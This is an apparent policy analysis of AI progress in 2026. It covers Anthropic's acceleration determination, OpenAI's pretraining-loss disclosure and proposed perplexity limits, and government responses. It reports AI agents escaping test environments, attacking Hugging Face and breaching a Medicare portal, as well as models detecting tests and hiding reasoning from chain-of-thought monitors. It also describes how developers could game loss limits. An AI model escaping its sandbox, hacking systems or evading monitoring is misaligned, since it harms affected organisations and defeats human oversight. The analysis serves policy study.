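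The rules on outside review are firmer, but they may have a gap because Anthropic based its determination on future models. Anthropic must get a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which is one it concludes has crossed this threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has, it could argue that the mandatory review does not yet apply. In its separate plan for the threshold, it still promises review by at least one outsider.

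It is also unclear when Anthropic must publish a new analysis. The deadline is 30 days after it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has publicly analysed. If the November determination counted as such a decision, the analysis would be due by about 10 December. Otherwise, Anthropic could wait for its next regular report, due by mid-February. On 5 November, in the statement that ETV Bharat printed, Sam McCandlish promised an analysis "in the coming weeks" of where the company stood against its policy.

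An earlier version of the policy was stricter. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a pledge to stop training past a set threshold unless the company could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, and an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Nine months later, the company unilaterally delayed its next model. Because the delay was voluntary, Anthropic could choose its length and end it without changing the policy.

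### Did Anthropic read the evidence in its own favour?

A company that judges itself has an incentive to decide borderline cases in its own favour, and there is weak evidence that Anthropic did. In February it counted a missing survey answer as a sign of low risk, in August its public report understated the acceleration, and in November it admitted that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration in time. All three errors made progress look slower or safer. If errors in either direction were equally likely, this would happen by chance one time in eight. Outside reviewers also probably look harder for errors of this kind, which weakens the evidence further.

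The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, made a broader accusation on 18 November. Its statement, described in Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, said that Anthropic was using its reputation for safety to win trust while quietly retreating from its commitments, including the pledge to pause. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and people who disagree about how fast AI should advance. They were right that the company had removed the pledge. The later six-week delay partly answers the criticism, but it does not commit Anthropic to stop if its safeguards prove inadequate.

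Anthropic's own account has considerable support. McCandlish said that the company had started the work with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Anthropic gave METR a private report that contradicted the confident tone of the public one, and allowed METR to say so. METR also agreed both times that the risk of catastrophe was low, even though it thought the February argument for this was inadequate. In November, Anthropic decided, without waiting for current models to prove it, that it had met the threshold, whereas a company that interpreted every doubt in its own favour would be expected to wait.

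The timing of the share sale could support either side. Anthropic disclosed the determination nine days before its shares began trading, when bad news could have lowered the price, though investors may not have seen it as bad news. Mint notes that the prospectus described Claude's help in building its successors as a "virtuous cycle" that could give the company a competitive advantage. A company can also face lawsuits over a misleading prospectus, so it has a stronger reason to be candid there than in a voluntary safety report.

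The standard of proof probably mattered at least as much as the company's motives. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its biological safeguards because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. By the same standard, it would have had to treat the acceleration threshold as met in August 2026, when it privately considered a doubling plausible. This would have added little burden, since it already planned to carry out most of the measures attached to the threshold. Anthropic could then have made the decision up to 88 days earlier, while METR's investigation was still under way.

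## OpenAI's pretraining loss record and the proposal to set limits by it

Anthropic kept most of the evidence about its acceleration private. On 22 November 2026, its rival OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, figures that AI companies usually keep private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the figures and proposed that companies agree on limits to AI development based partly on pretraining loss.

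### How pretraining loss works

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which developers then train further to reason and follow instructions. They measure the base model's loss on text kept out of training. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

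Suppose a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25%. The negative natural logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 0.77. This loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

Scaling laws describe how loss falls as developers use more computing power. A common form is

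L = E + A/C^α

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the floor, the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above it. A loss of 0.90 would fall to 0.82, then 0.76, then 0.70. Each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before, so a company that expands its compute steadily should see its loss fall more and more slowly.

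### The break in OpenAI's record

OpenAI tested 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. As Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it then barely changed through GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics.

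In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. Until a break in February 2026, loss fell by 0.022 a year. Afterwards it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the old pace and takes about 11 months at the new one.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's figure for the ratio ranges from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The old pace was so close to zero that a small change in it changes the ratio a lot.

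The capabilities of OpenAI's models did not grow seven times as fast either. According to Techkoll, METR found no matching break in Epoch AI's capability index or in METR's own index. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that progress on OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's index has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 since late 2024.

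METR suggested a possible reason on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason before they answer, and loss does not measure this. Progress in 2024 and 2025 may have come mainly from better reasoning, and progress in 2026 more from better base models. Overall capability could then have risen fairly steadily while its main source changed. METR published this hypothesis in a research note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

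### Compute, methods or data

More compute is probably part of the explanation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. OpenAI was short of chips, and continuing the older trend in pretraining compute would have tied up about half its supply for three months. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems around March 2026, then applied two years of delayed research and unused compute within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud in similar terms at the time.

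If gw is right, much of the acceleration was OpenAI catching up, and it should fade once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Anthropic's record fits this account. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because it had kept falling before then. gw criticised METR for leaving this explanation out of its analysis.

OpenAI attributes the break mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Employee accounts reported by iXBT broadly agree. They say people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one pretraining specialist credited an AI agent with important ones.

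The effects of compute and methods are hard to separate even with full data, because some methods work better in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. If a company adopts such a design while also enlarging its runs, part of the gain depends on both changes, and there is no single correct way to divide that part between compute and methods.

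Loss could also fall because the training data more closely resemble the test. OpenAI's test consists of its own code, so adding similar code to the training data could lower the loss without making the model much better at anything else. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used ten benchmarks instead of loss to compare datasets and training methods from 2019 to 2025. They found that in small training runs, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Better data can therefore bring real progress, but loss on one text doesn't show whether the data have improved or only match the test more closely.

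The tokenizer can also affect the score. Suppose a model's losses on a text add up to 270. If the tokenizer splits the text into 300 tokens, the average loss is 0.90, but an equally good model that splits it into 270 longer tokens scores 1.00. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An uncorrected change could have hidden progress before 2026 and inflated METR's ratio, but it would not explain the later fall unless the tokenizer changed again.

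METR could tell from 13 scores and their dates that the pace had changed and roughly by how much, but not why. Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against training compute, which would show whether loss fell further than expected from the extra compute alone. Testing the same models on other texts, such as another company's code, would help show whether the training data had merely become more similar to the test data.

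### Nine months between the break and its disclosure

| Date | Event | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI's researchers expect GPT-6 to resume the growth in pretraining compute | The public |
| February 2026 | The break in METR's later fit | OpenAI |
| About March | Brockman describes Spud as two years of research arriving together | The public, without loss figures |
| 22 November | OpenAI publishes its loss record | The public |
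| 24 November | METR publishes its calculation | The public |

OpenAI may not have been able to recognise the break in February. The first improved models might have been the result of luck, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 only roughly matched the older GPT-4.5. But on METR's fitted line, loss fell by about 0.04 between February and May, as much as it would have fallen in nearly two years at the old pace. OpenAI could therefore probably see the change by late spring, or somewhat earlier because a company can measure a base model's loss before releasing it.

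That was about six months before the public saw the figures. METR published its analysis two days after OpenAI released the data, so nearly all of the delay came before the release.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Other companies followed quickly. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on the same test, with the same tokenizer. Anthropic published its curve on 4 December, although Mowshowitz had expected legal restrictions after its share sale to delay this until the 14th.

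### The proposed limits

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to specify in advance what they must achieve in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour before they cross it. His example of such a requirement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. On 30 November, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed agreed limits that would change as companies showed their safeguards were adequate, and suggested perplexity as the measure.

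The main reason for limiting pretraining is that AI may soon speed it up. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental improvements, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as early as 2027, and he doubts that safety research could keep up. A limit on loss would apply regardless of how much of the research AI had done.

A limit on pretraining loss would also account for more efficient training, which a limit on compute would miss. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. Developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so they could apply a limit before they have a finished model to test.

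Choosing the limit is harder. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. At the 2026 pace, a company would go from 0.76 to that range in about four and a half to six months. If the limit were 0.70 and better monitoring took a year to develop, a company would have to start work at a loss of about 0.86 to have the monitoring ready in time. OpenAI and Microsoft have already passed that level, so they would probably have to stop at the limit and wait for the monitoring.

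Equal reductions in loss may not represent equal progress, because nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the removable loss if that floor is 0.50, but 55% if it is 0.65. Companies that set each new limit 0.05 below the last could therefore allow much larger advances than they intended.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. His first objection to using loss as a limit was that it leaves out reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. IT之家 gives these figures:

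| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. This is strong evidence against setting limits by loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. He had also already acknowledged that reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity.

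Kaplan also warned that companies could respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning. If the rewards are flawed, a model may learn to pursue high scores or develop goals its developers did not intend. He noted that Anthropic's models with more pretraining had recently scored lower on automated tests for misalignment, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. He acknowledged that this is only suggestive, because larger models also notice more often that they are being tested.

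Kaplan partly agreed with Pachocki about monitoring. A stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so better pretraining can make chain-of-thought monitoring less reliable.

A limit on pretraining would not stop research into it either. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's point that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. When the limit was lifted, they could apply them all at once, much as OpenAI may have done with its backlog in 2026, so a slower average pace could end in a larger jump.

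Kaplan would combine several measures instead. Besides capability indices, he suggests testing directly whether models can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, and placing outside auditors inside companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. These measures would cover more of the danger than loss does, but several are harder to reduce to a single number that rivals could agree on.

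### When an indicator becomes a trigger

Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies could game the measure. This follows from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. OpenAI's researchers have tried for years to make loss as low as possible. Under a limit, a company would benefit from reporting a high loss, which is much easier to achieve than a low one.

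A company could evade the limit by leaving code that resembles the test out of pretraining and adding it in a later stage. It could also switch to a tokenizer with longer tokens, or stop pretraining just above the limit and give the rest of the training another name. Pachocki notes that new methods can blur the line between training phases. A company might do some of these things for ordinary technical reasons, so outsiders would have trouble proving evasion.

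If companies game the limit, a loss above it becomes weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose 30% of new models are dangerous, and that 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones have a loss below the limit. A model above the limit then has about a 9% chance of being dangerous. If gaming keeps the loss above the limit for half of the dangerous models that would have crossed it, that chance rises to 22%. There are also fewer alarms, which could look like an improvement in safety.

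Better measurement would make gaming harder. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested reporting bits per byte, which removes the advantage of longer tokens by dividing the total loss by the length of the text rather than by the number of tokens. An outside auditor could also test base models on text the companies have not seen and compare the results with the abilities of the finished models. Kaplan's preferred benchmarks would need similar protection, because a company can lower a capability score by putting less effort into the test.

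Companies could also use some indicators only as warnings, without attaching automatic restrictions. OpenAI published its loss record when a low loss had no consequences. If a loss of 0.70 meant halting development, a company at 0.72 would have a strong reason to stop publishing its results, unless the agreement also required it to report them.

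## How governments responded to signs of acceleration in 2026

Most of the evidence about faster AI research stayed inside AI companies, so governments in 2026 reacted mainly to what models could do in the outside world, especially hacking. The clearest sign came on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company gave access only to selected organisations and said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser.

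### Mythos Preview and the first alarms

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, so it could compare Claude Mythos Preview with earlier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. AppSec Adventures (2026), a blog that summarised the evaluation, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The blog also reports that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

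AISI also shortened its estimate of how long AI's hacking ability took to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend, and that it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump. The answer made little immediate difference to a bank, which had to repair the same weaknesses either way, but it mattered more to a government deciding how soon to expect the next such model.

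Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of large banks on the day of the announcement. Some institutions with access to the model began repairing their systems. But *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve itself had no access for at least three months.

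In June the US government acted faster and more forcefully. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone that day. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant restriction on advanced AI so far.

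Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026). The company replied that the method revealed only minor, known problems, which other public models could also find. If that is right, the signal was very weak, because nearly every model has some minor jailbreak and finding one is little evidence that a particular model is unusually dangerous. The government did not explain its concern in detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had better evidence.

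The White House also announced on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the tests (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secrecy can stop developers from preparing for particular tests, but it also prevents outsiders from judging what result would lead the government to act.

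### The September call for a slowdown

In July, AI systems built by OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call.

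Amodei wanted companies to give evaluators access similar to employees' and democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of AI. He also wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for others.

President Donald Trump rejected the warning within two days. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he thought the dangers were exaggerated and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that China would overtake the United States during a moratorium. The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’: Trump dismisses AI danger warnings as a hoax* (2026) reports that Trump questioned why business leaders would ask for rules that might hurt their own companies.

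David Sacks, a White House adviser, made a more detailed case, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were far enough ahead to slow down without anyone's permission, and said he would support them if their unreleased models frightened them. In his view, they already had commercial reasons for caution, because customers want predictable products and a damaging cyberattack could expose them to lawsuits. He suspected they wanted rules that would burden competitors, and he doubted that METR was independent of Anthropic.

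Sacks was right that a company can restrain itself, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model in November. His argument is weaker for a long slowdown. If other companies are only months behind, two leaders that slow down will soon lose their lead, and the frontier will move at the others' pace. He also urged the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence, but he objected to any suspension of antitrust law. Antitrust lawyers would worry about just this kind of agreement, in which two dominant companies limit what they develop.

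### The White House accord on outside auditors

Trump met AI company leaders on 29 September, and six companies signed an accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their safety staff enough authority, hire outside auditors, and have independent board committees review progress. The accord had no enforcement mechanism, and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

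The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| By the end of | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for technical safeguards |
| January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house rules for those safeguards, and try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping its promises |

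No deadline applies to the audits themselves. A company could hire an auditor on time and still have no findings by the summer.

Evaluators doubt how much their tests could find. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test setting. NPR also reports that evaluators have an unequal relationship with the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. That partly supports Sacks's complaint about METR, but it is a better argument for rules on independence than for having no evaluators.

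PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Direct contact could get a warning to the president's staff sooner, but it could also make officials reluctant to deliver results the White House does not want.

### Britain, the European Union and a three-month reporting lag

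Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned in a speech on 30 November that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control, and announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles before a British AI bill. This could avoid conflicting national rules, but it delays British legislation until other governments agree. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months. If that doubling time held, they would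 have grown about fourfold by the time of a G20 agreement in June 2027.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

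The investigations concern those incidents, which the law may not cover. Some lawyers think its research exemption excludes such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption could also matter for acceleration, because a company can use a model for months to develop the next one without selling either.

Governments also need to learn of an event before they can respond. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Even if the government had been ready to act immediately, it would have responded about three months late. At METR's latest pace, time horizons grow by a factor of about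 1.8 in three months.

### Compulsory reporting and a speed limit

GovAI's September paper on an intelligence explosion, by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes ways to shorten these delays. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They acknowledge that an explosion is far from certain, but warn that once one begins, "the window for action may close" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*).

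The plan begins with information. GovAI wants governments to place auditors inside frontier companies and require reports on four matters:

- how far AI has automated research and development
- how fast AI is progressing
- how companies divide their research spending
- whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions.

If companies reported every quarter and had a month to prepare the figures, the oldest data in a report would be four months old, and time horizons could have more than doubled since then. An auditor inside a company could notice a change within days. Reports would still be useful for comparing companies and checking trends, as long as they all measured the same things.

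GovAI would then have governments set safety requirements that a company must meet to continue development, and monitor high-stakes experiments, which they could shut down. Some AI research would have to be done in isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection. Governments would also share incident reports and clarify how deterrence would work, since a country that feared a rival's decisive lead might otherwise start a conflict.

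The proposed speed limit would restrict how quickly capabilities grow. If the limit were 15 points a year on a capability index, a company improving by 29 points a year would use up its allowance in about six months and then have to wait. Unlike a capability threshold, such a limit could be set without knowing which level is dangerous, but it would need a trustworthy measure of progress. Companies would have the same reasons to game that measure as they would under the proposed limits on perplexity.

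Under the cost-loss rule, the signs seen in 2026 could justify the less burdensome measures, such as compulsory reporting and preparing the means to shut down experiments, even for someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely. Actually shutting down experiments would require stronger evidence.

The third part of the plan concerns society. GovAI recommends emergency plans for cyberattacks, disease outbreaks, labour disruption and loss of control. It also wants citizens, civil society and branches of government to be able to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI, because a large lead in AI could weaken checks on whoever holds it.

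### Preparing for many kinds of crisis

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, without first deciding which is most likely. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

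The researchers' method starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class, they vary three yes-or-no features to get a wide range of cases. For loss of control, the features are whether the capability is concentrated in few hands, whether the harm is tangible, and whether recursive self-improvement has taken place.

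They then list government capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, raters judge whether the capability would apply, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether any substitute exists. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Planners can apply different rules to the same ratings. A "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which a capability would be at least moderately effective and have no severe side effects.

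The researchers tested the method on 13 of 65 capabilities. Under most rules, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. But when the researchers counted only measures that could change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed models. Coordination therefore seems almost always useful but rarely enough by itself.

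The raters thought governments would generally need to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each independently had a 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time. A government with most of the necessary capabilities could therefore still fail.

These results are tentative. The research team made the ratings itself, nobody rated a capability more than twice, and the judgements concern crises that no government has faced. Mengesha and colleagues also do not say when a government should start building the more expensive capabilities, so their method cannot replace warning indicators. It does identify cheap first steps, such as choosing in advance which institution would lead in each type of crisis and checking whether officials have working contacts at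 AI companies and in allied governments.

The two plans complement each other fairly well. GovAI's reporting would give a government more warning time, and capability-based planning would help it respond faster. Either could fail without the other, because a government may receive excellent reports but have no means of acting on them, or have rehearsed plans but learn of the crisis too late to use them.

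### Amodei's proposed law and its critics

Amodei set out a plan for American legislation at the end of November. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would allow the government to block risky training. A company with a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

Suppose each new generation takes 90 days to build and depends on help from the previous one. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would lengthen the cycle to 104 days, a 60-day wait would lengthen it to 150, and a 90-day wait would double it to 180. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a similar one would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

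The law would need to define "much stronger", or a company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of slightly better models. Repeated waits would also use up more of a country's lead. If Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind and did not slow down, two 90-day delays could use up half or all of that lead. This is the strongest version of Trump's and Johnson's objection, and it explains why Amodei combines the wait with export controls and talks with China.

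*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Sacks again called them regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). That charge deserves attention because compliance costs favour large companies. It applies less to rules that cover only the largest developers, and a compulsory wait would restrict Anthropic's own most profitable research.

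A Republican and a Democrat introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, in Congress in July. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill's strictest rules would apply only to companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Licensed private organisations would judge whether these companies' safety frameworks were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. The bill would also allow emergency restrictions when a catastrophe seemed imminent, with review by officials and courts.

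Amuse on X worries that too few organisations would qualify as assessors and that companies might wait months to be assessed. A nine-month wait would be a serious problem for safety as well as competition. At the latest pace METR has estimated, AI time horizons would grow nearly sixfold in that time.

### Legislative time and model time

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*). But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any AI law would still have to survive a veto by an administration that favours light regulation. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers this a good opportunity for a narrow law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so supporters of stricter rules would need many Republican votes.

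In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared politicians facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The comparison fits legislation better than government in general. The table compares several kinds of action and assumes, except in the last row, that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Action | Time taken | Growth in time horizons |
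|---|---|---|
| Warning to banks about Mythos Preview | Same day | None |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Days after release | A few per cent |
| California's AI transparency law | 3 months from passage to effect | 1.8 times |
| Auditors under the White House accord | 5 to 6 months after the Hugging Face attack | About 3 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | 12 months from signature to effect | 10 times |
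| EU powers over general-purpose models | 26 months from adoption to enforcement | About 100 times, as measured by METR |

The figures for the three laws leave out the time it took to write and pass them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than three years before it became law. When the EU adopted the act in June 2024, the best models had time horizons of less than ten minutes. By the time the Commission could enforce the act's rules on such models, the longest publicly measured time horizon was at least 16 hours.

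The export order took effect within hours because the government already had the legal power to issue it. A law can therefore make later responses much faster, even if it takes years to pass. But officials who can act this quickly may do so on weak evidence, as they perhaps did in June, which is why the FRONTIER Act's provisions for review matter.

Detailed laws can also become outdated. Speaker Johnson said in September that technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI. A law that let an agency update its tests and thresholds would last longer than one that listed today's benchmarks, but Congress would have to trust the agency.

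### Whether a disaster would make governments act

Some people expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", meaning a visible AI disaster bad enough to frighten them but small enough to survive. The Straits Times considered significant safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before major incidents. A Chatham House study cited by Mengesha and colleagues offers some historical support for this view. It found that governments and companies built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, rather than beforehand.

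The events of 2026 only partly support the view. Duball credits the Hugging Face attack with starting the latest push for safety, and the White House accord followed within three months. But the accord was voluntary, and Trump still called the danger a hoax. One could argue that the attack was too small to be a fair test, since a disaster that cut off electricity or killed people would put far more pressure on politicians. The June order also shows that this administration will restrict a model when it sees a security threat.

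There may be no warning shot for the most serious danger. An intelligence explosion could begin with a company using unreleased models for research, without injuring anyone or interrupting any service. An AI system capable enough to escape human control might also avoid causing a small, obvious accident first. Hacking incidents are more likely to give a visible warning, but learning to prevent them would not necessarily protect against the dangers of faster AI research.

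People can also misread a warning. Amodei saw the Hugging Face attack as evidence that groups of AI agents might soon take over parts of the internet, while Sacks saw it as a reason for companies to make their products more reliable. Both readings fit the event, but they lead to very different policies. A government could respond to the next attack by tightening network security or restricting foreign users while companies continued to automate AI research without slowing down.

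Even a correctly understood warning can have little effect. According to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. Olson notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of model behaviour that outside evaluators would find problematic. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Frequent minor incidents may prompt improvements, but they may also lead people to see such behaviour as normal.

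Suppose there is a 60% chance that a warning shot comes before the main danger, a 50% chance that governments then understand it correctly, and a 50% chance that, if they do, they have measures in force in time. Waiting for a warning shot would protect people in only 15% of cases where the danger is real. If preparing laws and emergency plans beforehand raised the chance of acting in time from 50% to 90%, the figure would rise to 27%. Preparation is therefore worthwhile even if politicians do nothing drastic until a disaster happens, but in this example most of the risk remains unless they also act on earlier evidence.

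## Applying attack-warning methods to AI, and how lab monitoring differs

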